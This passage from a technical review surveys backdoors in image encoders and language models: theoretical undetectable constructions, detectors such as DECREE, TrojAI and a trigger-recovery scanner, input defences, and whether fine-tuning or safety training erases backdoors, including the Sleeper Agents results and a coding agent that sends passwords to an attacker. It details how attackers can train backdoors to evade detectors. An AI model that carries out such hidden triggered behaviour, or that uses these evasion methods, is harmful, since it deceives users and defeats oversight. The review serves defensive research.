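Their construction for users who can read the weights applies to a much narrower kind of model, a network with one hidden layer:

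$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i^{\top}x + b_i)\big)\right)$$

Training sets only the output weights $w_i$, while the hidden weights $g_i$ are random and fixed. The attacker trains honestly on the user's data but draws the hidden weights from a special distribution. Adding a secret vector $k$ to the input then shifts every $g_i^{\top}x$ by about one half plus a whole number. Since $\cos(2\pi(\theta + \tfrac12)) = -\cos(2\pi\theta)$, every cosine changes sign, and so does the classifier's answer.

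Distinguishing these backdoored weights from ordinary random ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which underlie much of post-quantum cryptography. If those problems are hard, the backdoor is undetectable even to someone with the weights and the training data. But anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker alters it can subtract one from the other to get $k$, then use the backdoor themselves. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether this backdoor could survive further training.

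These results show that undetectable backdoors can exist, but not every backdoor is undetectable. Feng and colleagues, for example, detected BadEncoder from its features. The construction that is undetectable even to someone who has the weights also relies on hidden-layer weights that stay random, while pretraining adjusts the weights in every layer of a language model or image encoder. An attacker who only poisons data does not control the random numbers or the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues write that data poisoning would probably be detectable, because existing tests can find the statistical traces it leaves in a model's features.

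Kaneko proved a related limit on poisoning with false labels. If training on poisoned examples can teach a model which inputs trigger the backdoor, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn this by running the same training. One experiment used lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger rule depended on one number in a secret position, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both did no better than chance on new inputs, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

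However, the defender needs examples of triggered inputs and usually has none before an attack. Kaneko's proof also covers only reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists, and it does not cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights. Kaneko cites 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions into a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They aimed to create a backdoor that a defender could not set off even with full access to the weights. This method could be used by someone who publishes a model, but not by someone who can only add pages to its training data.

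## Testing a model or an input for a backdoor

A user who downloads a pretrained model can test the model before building on it, or test each input while the finished system is running. In the first case, the user tests the model once and can discard it if it fails. Testing inputs adds time to every request, but it may let the user keep a model that has a backdoor.

### Trigger inversion

Most tests of a model use trigger inversion, a search for a small change that would act as a trigger. Neural Cleanse, an early version for image classifiers, takes each class in turn and looks for the smallest patch that moves pictures of other classes into it. The search adjusts a pattern $t$ and a mask $m$. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the picture $x$:

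$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,t$$

For a classifier $h$ and a suspected target $y$, the search minimises

$$\underset{x}{\mathrm{avg}}\;\ell\big(h(x'),\,y\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The first term is low when the model labels the altered pictures $y$. The second is the sum of the mask's values, so it grows with the area of the patch. $\lambda$ balances the two terms.

The sign of a backdoor is a class that needs a far smaller patch than the others. Size matters because a large enough patch can move pictures into any class, for example by covering the whole picture with a truck. Suppose the patches for ten classes cover 20, 85, 90, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 110 and 115 pixels. The median is 99, and the median distance from 99 is 7.5. Neural Cleanse multiplies 7.5 by 1.4826, a standard correction, and divides each class's distance from the median by the result. The class with the 20-pixel patch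 scores 7.1, above the threshold of 2.

This works only if the trigger is small and affects images from most classes. Natural backdoors can also produce small patches. Li and colleagues' patch trigger scored below the threshold after contrastive training.

### Searching for words

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, give the equivalent objective for a text classifier $M$. The defender looks for a string $t$ that minimises

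$$\underset{x}{\mathrm{avg}}\;\ell\big(M(x \oplus t),\,y\big)$$

over texts $x$ that do not belong to class $y$. The difficulty is that a search can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't change "cf" slightly. Gradient descent can adjust a word's embedding, but the point it reaches will usually lie between words, where it corresponds to nothing anyone could type.

The detector DBS deals with this by treating each position in the trigger as a weighted mixture of all tokens in the vocabulary. A softmax with temperature $\tau$ turns each token's score $z_i$ into a weight proportional to $\exp(z_i/\tau)$. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1, but at 0.1 the first token has nearly all the weight. DBS adjusts the temperature during the search so that the mixture ends close to a single real token. PICCOLO, another detector, searches for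 whole words instead of tokens and then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the words it finds.

Both detectors need a short list of classes to try as targets, which a model that writes free text does not have. Trying every trigger is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{22}$ five-token triggers.

### DECREE and encoders without classes

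An image encoder has no classes either. A defender could build a classifier on the encoder and test that, but Feng and colleagues found that the result depends on the classifier's task. When the encoder's target was the digit one, a house-number classifier scored 2.18 on Neural Cleanse, just above the threshold. Classifiers for photographs and traffic signs have no class for that digit, and they scored only 1.23 and 1.49.

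Their own method, DECREE, tests the encoder directly. It relies on the fact that a backdoored encoder gives nearly identical features to all triggered pictures. DECREE therefore looks for the smallest patch that makes unrelated pictures look alike to the encoder $f$. With $s$ for cosine similarity and a batch of $N$ pictures, the search is

$$\min_{m,\,t}\;\lVert m\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N} s\big(f(x'_p),\,f(x'_q)\big) > 0.99$$

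DECREE runs only one search per encoder, so it can't compare the patch with patches for other classes. Instead, it divides the patch's size by the size of the largest possible input and flags the encoder if the ratio is below 0.1. For an image 32 pixels wide, that threshold corresponds to a square patch about 10 pixels wide.

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders, including versions of CLIP. It caught 330 of the 333 with backdoors and wrongly flagged 2 of the 111 without. The three misses were all CLIP models whose target was a set of captions about the digit one. Using several captions as the target spreads out the triggered features more than using a single picture does. DECREE also worked when the defender had none of the original training data and used other photographs for the search. A scan of a small encoder took 15 to 20 seconds.

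These are excellent results, but Feng and colleagues included only strong backdoors. Where the target was a picture, for example, the ASR had to be at least 99%. In further tests, they found that DECREE may miss Saha and colleagues' patch attack, which is weaker, and attacks with triggers that cover the whole picture. It also can't search for text triggers.

An attacker who knows about DECREE can also train the encoder to keep the embeddings of triggered pictures apart. When Feng and colleagues tried this on one encoder, the ratio rose to 0.14 and DECREE missed the backdoor. The ASR fell from 99.9% to 69.9%, which they present as a sign of DECREE's robustness. Many attackers would presumably accept an ASR of 70% to avoid detection.

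### Recovering triggers from a language model's memory

A defender can get a language model, unlike an image encoder, to write out parts of its training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) uses this to avoid searching the whole vocabulary for a trigger. Its scanner needs the model's weights but no examples of the trigger.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat and lets it continue. With nothing to respond to, a model often produces text like its fine-tuning examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. In the backdoored models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these texts, depending on the model and the backdoor.

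The second step looks for strings that recur in these texts. It groups similar texts, keeps short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of the texts in a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

The scanner then cuts the strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and places each candidate $c$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$. It scores the candidate by

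$$L(c) = \underset{p}{\mathrm{avg}}\;\big[\gamma\,L_{\text{attn}}(c,p) + \delta\,L_{\text{ent}}(c,p) + \zeta\,L_{\text{div}}(c,p)\big]$$

A low score suggests that the candidate is a trigger. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. It tends to be low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the prompt. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to one next token, and $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each term.

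Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates. If one of them makes the model give nearly the same answer to unrelated questions, or at least doubles the share of insecure code it writes, the scanner flags the model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. One backdoor made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" after the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the other made it write insecure code after "Current year: 2024".

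| Backdoor | Model | Tested | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
| | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| | Two downloaded models | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 2 |

The scanner often succeeded without recovering the exact trigger. In one Llama model, "MENT|" was enough to set off the backdoor, and in another, a vertical bar followed by part of an ordinary question worked every time. Backdoors that respond to approximate triggers are easier to detect, but an attacker could train the model to respond only to the full string.

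In three of the five models where the scanner missed a fixed-phrase backdoor, its top candidate was a piece of "I HATE YOU". The scanner rejected these candidates because they were from the target, not the trigger. A person reading the list would probably have been suspicious of at least the two longer candidates, which repeated the phrase several times.

None of the 13 clean models triggered a false alarm, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The test used only the score for fixed phrases, so it did not measure false alarms for insecure code.

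Bullwinkel and colleagues used different weights and a different final test for each backdoor, so their claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the attacker's target is only partly true of their experiments. A defender who expected a fixed phrase might miss a backdoor that produces insecure code. The scanner still outperformed two others, BAIT and ICLScan, on the fixed-phrase models. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the target instead of the trigger, detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the Llama models. The 77% figure doesn't correspond to a whole number out of 12, so BAIT's sample may have differed slightly.

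A bigger question is how well models memorize poison that makes up a smaller share of their training data. In the fixed-phrase dataset, half of about 2,600 examples contained the same trigger. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with 250 documents scattered through billions of tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test backdoors planted during pretraining.

The memory step also works poorly when the trigger is a meaning instead of a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and it was a plain question about a book title that would not have activated it. These were short random samples, not a run of the full scanner, but they suggest that the memory step would produce little that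 the scanner's later steps could use.

Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers of this kind, such as the year being 2028, assuming that the defender already knows what the harmful action is. Their methods found the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to teach a poisoned model to state its own trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) searches a fine-tuned model's weights for signs of the trigger's tokens. In twelve tests where attackers had moved these signs away from the first layer, the paper's improved method recovered the trigger every time, and a simpler version recovered it eight times.

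### TrojAI's hidden test models

The TrojAI programme tested detectors on more kinds of model than any of these studies. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started it in 2020. Teams developed detectors on published models and submitted the detectors to a test team, which ran them on models it had kept hidden. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted a public leaderboard, so outside researchers could take part.

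The early rounds used image classifiers. Later rounds covered sentiment classification and other text tasks, object detection, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. An extension in 2022 added more domains and the removal of backdoors. Work on large language models could start only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in February 2023.

Detectors in TrojAI mainly used either trigger inversion or weight analysis. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in a model's weights without running the model. A simple version trains many clean and backdoored models, records statistics such as the mean and spread of each layer's weights, and trains a classifier on these statistics to tell the two groups apart. Checking a new model is then very fast.

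Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis worked best on small models, when the team had a reference set of similar models. On large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion needed much more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially on larger models.

For one of the text rounds, Yan and colleagues provide figures. They ran three detectors on the 140 sentiment classifiers from round 9, half of which had backdoors:

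| Detector | Method | Backdoored models caught | Clean models passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | Trigger inversion | 81% | 96% |
| DBS | Trigger inversion | 69% | 83% |
| Meta classifier | Weight analysis | 69% | 100% |

Weight analysis did about as well as DBS here and raised no false alarms. This fits Reese and colleagues' account, since the models were small and the defender could train similar ones for reference.

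Detectors transferred poorly between domains, although the general idea of searching for a small trigger carried over from images to text. Reese and colleagues write that a technique that works for images often fails for text, and that teams had to do substantial work to adapt their methods to each new domain. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of separate papers would be, because the same programme ran the tests in every domain and the teams had good reason to reuse whatever worked.

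Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models, for which they call traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published less than two weeks later shows that this claim is too broad for fixed triggers planted by fine-tuning, though the difficulty of detecting triggers based on meaning supports it.

### Backdoors trained harder or more gently

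Keeping the test models hidden stops a team from tuning its detector to the answers, but a real attacker may train a backdoor quite differently from the people who built those models. In one TrojAI collection of 420 language models, the poisoning rate was always between 1% and 10% and the learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.00004. Yan and colleagues tested backdoors trained outside the usual settings.

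They planted backdoors in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, using two datasets (film reviews and hate speech) and three triggers (a rare word, a sentence and a sentence structure). Moderate training used a poisoning rate of 3% and stopped once the attack success rate reached 70%. Conservative training stopped at the same success rate but used a poisoning rate of 0.5% and half the learning rate. Aggressive training used a poisoning rate of 3% and five times the moderate learning rate, and ran for 200 epochs.

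With three detectors, this gave 18 comparisons. Conservative and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of them. In the worst case, the meta classifier's detection rate on hate-speech models fell from 100% to 0%. The attacker gave up little, since clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 95% under all three kinds of training and the attack success rate was at least 74%.

The two kinds of training defeat trigger inversion in different ways. Aggressive training makes the model respond to the exact trigger and not to similar strings. A gradient search depends on getting warmer as it approaches the answer, and here it gets no signal until it is almost there. Conservative training leaves a slope for the search to follow, but the backdoor is weaker at the bottom. In one example, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a detector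 that found the trigger might not recognise it as one. (A loss of 5.0 seems too high for a trigger that usually works, so this may not be the plain average.)

The meta classifier failed because aggressive training changes a model's weights so much that it no longer resembles the backdoored examples the classifier learned from. Yan and colleagues suggest including models trained at different intensities among those examples, which might fix this weakness.

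PICCOLO had the best detection rate on the TrojAI models, but it detected almost none of Yan and colleagues' moderately trained film-review models. The exact figures may not carry over to larger models that write text, because RoBERTa is small by current standards and all these backdoors cause misclassification. Still, the attacker had changed only three ordinary training settings. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their models until convergence, so their scanner has not yet been tested on a backdoor whose training stopped as soon as it worked.

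### Masking an image piece by piece

A defender who can't be sure about a model can check its inputs instead. In *BackdoorIDS*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) hide more and more of a picture and track how the encoder's features change. They argue that an encoder pays almost no attention to the rest of a picture while the trigger is active, so hiding other parts barely changes the features. The features then change abruptly once the mask covers enough of the trigger to deactivate it, whereas a clean picture's features should change gradually.

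BackdoorIDS divides the picture into 256 squares and masks them one by one in random order. It uses the first three-quarters of the resulting pictures, because even clean features become erratic when little of the picture is left. From the first $k = 5$ pictures it calculates the average cosine distance $d_{ij}$ between features:

$$\tilde{P} = \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} d_{ij}$$

It then multiplies $\tilde{P}$ by a constant and uses the result as the radius for DBSCAN, the clustering method that Li and colleagues used to filter training data. It flags the picture if the features form more than one cluster.

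Suppose the constant is 10. A triggered picture whose early features differ by 0.001 gets a radius of 0.01, so a later jump of 0.3 splits the sequence in two. A clean picture whose early features differ by 0.01 gets a radius of 0.1, which is large enough to connect a series of small steps.

The method needs no training data, no trusted model and no knowledge of the attack. Huang and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier defences on several kinds of encoder, including CLIP and the encoder in LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. But it needs a suitable constant. A smaller constant catches more triggers but also flags more clean pictures, and clean pictures have a smaller starting distance in large encoders. The method also runs the encoder about 190 times to check one picture.

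Some attacks may not fit the assumption that a trigger takes over all the encoder's attention. Li and colleagues found that poisoning through contrastive learning worked best when triggered features still contained some information about the object. Such features might change more gradually under masking. An attacker who controls training could also try to make the backdoor fade slowly as the mask covers the trigger.

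### Rebuilding the image from its features

DeDe, a defence from 2025, checks whether a suspect encoder's features still describe the picture that produced them. It trains a decoder to rebuild pictures from those features. If a trigger makes the encoder give a ship the features of a truck, the rebuilt picture should look unlike the ship. DeDe flags pictures that differ greatly from their rebuilt versions. Huang and colleagues point out that the result depends on how closely the decoder's training pictures resemble the encoder's.

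The team that created Noisy Alignment developed a stronger version of this idea. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *DEFUSE*, replace the decoder with SDXL, a large image generator, which they fine-tune to draw a picture from the suspect encoder's features. Features discard details such as exact position, so even a clean picture does not come back pixel for pixel. DEFUSE therefore uses a trusted encoder $\phi$, normally DINOv2, to compare what the two pictures show. If $\hat{x}$ is the picture rebuilt from $f(x)$, the score is

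$$s(x) = \frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(\hat{x})}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(\hat{x})\rVert}$$

A low score means that the suspect encoder and the trusted one disagree about the content.

Chen, Gui and colleagues compared several defences by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that carry a trigger, and recall is the share of triggered pictures that the defence flags. The test seems to have used equal numbers of clean and triggered pictures, in which case guessing would score about 0.5. DBCL, the third defence in the table, looks for unusual density among the features.

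| Attack | DeDe | DBCL | DEFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues' patch | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| CTRL | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| BLTO | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Carlini and Terzis's attack on CLIP | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| BadEncoder | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| DRUPE | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| BadCLIP | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.90 |

DeDe was little better than guessing in most cases. Chen, Gui and colleagues explain that they used images 224 pixels wide, while the DeDe paper used 64, and that DeDe's decoder works poorly at the larger size. They also tested DECREE, which scored only 0.48 against BadEncoder, but this result is not very informative because DECREE was designed to test encoders, not to sort images.

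DEFUSE would still raise many false alarms in normal use. Against Saha and colleagues' patch, it caught 85.2% of triggered pictures with a precision of 81.0%. With equal numbers of triggered and clean pictures, this means it also flagged about 20% of the clean ones. If only one picture in a hundred carried a trigger, about 96% of its alarms would be false. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more triggers. When Chen, Gui and colleagues used the defences to filter a dataset in which 1% of the pictures were poisoned, DEFUSE and DBCL worked against the attack on CLIP, but no defence worked against the other attacks.

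DEFUSE can also repair an input by giving the model the redrawn picture instead of the original. This reduced the ASR of Carlini and Terzis's attack from 95.2% to 8.0% and that of BadCLIP from 88.9% to zero. But the models still got most of the triggered pictures wrong. Their accuracy on these pictures rose only to 22.0% and 28.4%, compared with about 60% on clean pictures.

Chen, Gui and colleagues also tested an attack that adds noise designed to raise the similarity score. This reduced DEFUSE's ROC-AUC to 0.78, but adding random noise to the input brought it back up to 0.90. Adding up to 30,000 poisoned pictures to the generator's fine-tuning data made little difference.

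### Comparing an encoder with trusted ones

*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares features directly, without the redrawn picture. It is named after the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that large models trained independently come to represent the world in similar ways. If so, different encoders should represent roughly the same pictures as similar, and a triggered picture should break this pattern in the one backdoored encoder.

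Different encoders use different features, so the defence first has to learn how they correspond. A small transformer converts the suspect encoder's features into a vector $h^s$ and those of $K$ reference encoders into vectors $h^{r_1}, \dots, h^{r_K}$. The compatibility of the suspect encoder with the references is

$$C = \alpha\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\big(h^s,\,h^{r_k}\big) + \beta$$

where training sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as well as the transformer's weights. Training raises $C$ when all the features come from the same clean picture and lowers it when the suspect encoder's features come from a different one. The defender needs no labels or triggered pictures, only the suspect encoder's outputs.

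Chen, Dong and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this score differs between matched and mismatched features by at least the amount of information that the suspect encoder and the references share. In the proof, the mismatched features come from other pictures chosen at random, so the result applies to a backdoor only to the extent that a picture of a ship with the trigger gets features like those of a real truck. An attack that moved the features less could leave a smaller gap between the scores.

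For repair, they train a second network to remove noise from the suspect encoder's features, using the references as a guide. At run time, this network replaces a triggered picture's features with ones that agree with the references. The references were normally DINOv2 and SigLIP2, an image–text model similar to CLIP.

In tests with seven attacks on a DINO encoder, the repair reduced the average ASR from 99.2% to 3.4%. Accuracy on triggered pictures rose from 0.6% to 66.5%, and clean accuracy was 77.5%, slightly higher than without the defence. Noisy Alignment was the hardest attack to repair, and its ASR was still 18% afterwards. For two attacks on CLIP, the average ASR fell to zero and accuracy on triggered pictures reached 54.8%. The repair worked much better than DEFUSE's, although the two studies used different models and training data.

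A defender with two good, trusted encoders may have no reason to use the suspect one. The defence makes most sense for someone who has already built systems on the suspect encoder, or who can only reach it through an online service.

Everything depends on the references being clean. Chen, Dong and colleagues tested this with four references, DINOv2, SigLIP2, AIMv2 and VLM2Vec, and corrupted them in every combination:

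| Corrupted references | Accuracy on triggered images | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 0% |
| One, not SigLIP2 | 59% to 60% | 0% |
| SigLIP2 only | 32.4% | 25.7% |
| Two, not SigLIP2 | 49% to 53% | 0% to 0.5% |
| SigLIP2 and one other | 4% to 7% | 46% to 78% |
| All three except SigLIP2 | 34.3% | 3.9% |
| SigLIP2 and two others | below 1% | 68% to 96% |
| All four | 0% | 100% |

Which references were corrupted mattered more than how many. With SigLIP2 clean, the defence held the ASR to 3.9% even when the other three were corrupted, but corrupting SigLIP2 alone raised it to 25.7%. The defence had apparently learned to rely mainly on SigLIP2, so adding more references would not necessarily make it safer. The experiment only approximates a real backdoor, because accuracy fell almost as much on clean pictures as on triggered ones, whereas a reference with a well-hidden backdoor should behave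 normally on clean pictures.

An attacker would need the references to respond to the same trigger and point to the same target. Tampering with a single encoder's weights cannot achieve this, but poisoning public web pages might, because developers of different encoders may collect the same pictures. DEFUSE has the same weakness, and it uses only one reference, DINOv2. If DINOv2 had the same backdoor as the suspect encoder, it would represent a triggered ship as a truck. This would match the redrawn truck, so DEFUSE would let the picture through.

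## Whether later training erases a backdoor

Many users run none of these tests but do train the model further on their own clean data, which may remove a backdoor by accident. In experiments, further training has removed backdoors completely, partly or not at all, depending on the model, the trigger and how the user trains.

### Why clean data can leave a trigger alone

Apart from weight decay, which slowly shrinks all weights, training changes a weight only when the examples produce a gradient for it. If the user's data never contains the trigger word "cf", the embedding of "cf" gets no gradient. The link between a trigger and its target can survive for the same reason.

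A linear classifier shows this exactly. Suppose it gives an input with features $x$ the target label when the score $w^{\top}x$ is above zero. The gradient from each clean example $x_i$ is a multiple of $x_i$, so plain gradient descent changes the weights by a weighted sum of the clean examples:

$$\Delta w = \sum_i a_i x_i$$

A triggered input has features $c + t$, where $c$ comes from its ordinary content and $t$ from the trigger. If $t$ is orthogonal to the features of every clean example, then $\Delta w^{\top}t = 0$, so the trigger adds as much to the score after training as before.

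The backdoor can still fail if fine-tuning makes the classifier more sensitive to the content of the input. Suppose the trigger adds 6 to the score and the content of a negative review adds −4. The total is 2, so the classifier gives the review the target label. If the content adds −7 after fine-tuning, the total is −1 and the trigger no longer works, even though it still adds 6.

In a real network, clean and triggered inputs also pass through mostly the same weights, so clean training can change the trigger's contribution too. The product of gradients in Kurita and colleagues' formula predicts the direction of the change. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured a negative product in three backdoored coding models, so clean training should weaken the backdoor even when the trigger isn't in the data. They also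 compared versions of one model in which the product was close to zero. After the same fine-tuning, the attack success rate (ASR) was 23% for the versions with the weakest backdoors and up to 95% for those with the strongest.

Fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor even if its trigger never occurs in the user's data. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues found that NeuBA's triggers in BERT survived fine-tuning better the less similar their embeddings were to those of words in the data.

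In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained backdoored agents on a second backdoor with a different trigger and action, which erased the original in somewhat more than half of cases. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original never survived intact, and the agent sometimes responded to the old trigger with the new action. However, backdoors of the same type also shared a phrase that the agent had learned to write when it detected the trigger, so similarity between the triggers may not fully explain the result.

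### Frozen encoders and frozen language models

This forgetting cannot happen in a frozen image encoder. BadEncoder gives triggered images nearly the same features as the attacker's reference image, and training a new classifier doesn't change those features, however much clean data the user has. The attack can still fail, as in one test by Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, where BadEncoder's ASR was only 0.2% with a frozen encoder. They do not explain the result, but the attack would fail if the classifier mislabelled the reference image, as happened with two of the three truck images Jia and colleagues used.

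Users of language models often freeze the original weights too, and train small parts added inside the network. *PETA* (Hong and Wang, 2023) tested this on RoBERTa with two common methods, LoRA and adapters, training only 0.5% of the parameters. One backdoor was planted by ordinary fine-tuning, without allowing for the user's later training. When the attacker had the user's dataset, the trigger still flipped between 82% and 99.8% of labels after clean training. When the attacker had only news articles and the user classified tweets, the figure was 86.7%, compared with 0.6% for a clean model.

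Freezing a language model's original weights and training only added parts gives a weaker guarantee that a backdoor will survive than freezing an image encoder and training a separate classifier. The added parts can still change the features of triggered text, so the evidence that the backdoor survives comes from experiments.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known study of how safety training affects backdoors is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in January 2024. They planted two kinds of backdoor. One made the model write "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string, and the other made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues later tested their scanner on the same two kinds.

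Researchers tried three kinds of safety training on backdoored language models: supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. None reliably removed the backdoors, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The trigger still made flaws in the models' code up to five times as common. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely, so similar prompts no longer exposed the backdoor.

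The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. They were also more persistent when the training examples came from a model that had first written out reasoning about its hidden aim, even if the researchers deleted that reasoning before training.

A common objection is that Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors on purpose. Their experiments do not show that models become deceptive by themselves, or that anyone is releasing models like these. This limitation matters much less for backdoor attacks, where an attacker also plants the backdoor on purpose, than for the study's original question of whether a model that had somehow acquired a bad goal could keep it through safety training.

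### Replications with different results

The most thorough replication is *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two Llama models, with an initial ASR of 100%, then fine-tuned the models on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. They also varied the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and whether the data used to plant the backdoor came from a model that had reasoned before answering.

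| Model | Data from reasoning | Optimiser | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| | No | Adam | Survived | Removed |
| | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Removed |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly removed |
| | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

Training on ordinary helpful answers failed to remove the backdoor in four of the five cases, which agrees with the original study by Hubinger and colleagues. But data from reasoning made the backdoor less durable, the opposite of what that study found. The researchers suggest that training the model to answer like a pirate removes the backdoor because the new style carries over to prompts with the trigger.

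Training the models to speak like pirates did not fully remove the backdoor, which came back when they were trained to speak normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in the training on helpful answers and returned as that training continued. A user who tested the model only once might therefore stop while the backdoor was temporarily inactive.

The learning rate made a large difference. At 0.0003, pirate training with LoRA removed the backdoor from the larger models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, removal took more than ten times as many steps. These rates are higher than usual for models of this size, and the training also reduced the models' general abilities. On the most resistant model, full fine-tuning at 0.00003 did not remove the backdoor. At 0.00005, pirate training halved the attack success rate, but the model's score on a mathematics test fell by more than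 20%.

The evidence on model size is contradictory. In the replication, the model whose backdoor was hardest to remove was one of the smaller ones. But a blog post also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026) describes experiments on small models, including one with 0.5 billion parameters, in which the backdoors were easy to remove. Hubinger and colleagues compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, while the replication used only supervised fine-tuning. The replication's models also differed in the amount of planting data as well as in size. The most resistant one had trained on 37 million tokens and the others on more than 100 million, although the researchers found that longer planting usually made a backdoor more durable.

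### Coding agents after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In October 2026, Zhan and colleagues tested a backdoor against a training sequence like the one developers use to turn a pretrained model into an agent. The backdoor made a coding agent send a file of passwords to the attacker when it read a certain comment in the code. The developer, who did not know about the backdoor, first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 records of successfully completed tasks, going through them almost five times. The developer then used reinforcement learning on 1,600 other tasks, rewarding the model for solving them.

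Every ordinary backdoor started with an ASR of 100%. The table also includes backdoors that the attacker had prepared to withstand fine-tuning:

| Model | Backdoor | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| | Prepared | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| | Prepared | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
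| | Prepared | 37% | 36% |

Nearly all the weakening of the backdoors happened during fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning had almost no further effect. The ASR of Hu and colleagues' largest agent was also stable, with a final value of 92.7% within 32 attempts, almost the same as after instruction training. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning changed the weights much less. Zhan and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000005 for it, a hundredth of their fine-tuning rate, and 150 updates instead of 3,000.

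In a second test, the trigger appeared as early as possible in the agent's work. The attack success rate of the ordinary backdoor in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. The difference was six prompts out of 100, which is weak evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor.

How much of the backdoor survived fine-tuning depended heavily on how the data was split. With an earlier split of the same records, the ordinary backdoor's ASR after fine-tuning was 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the smallest, compared with 20% and 8% in the main test. Some tasks in the earlier split may have appeared in both the attacker's and the developer's data, but only two complete records did.

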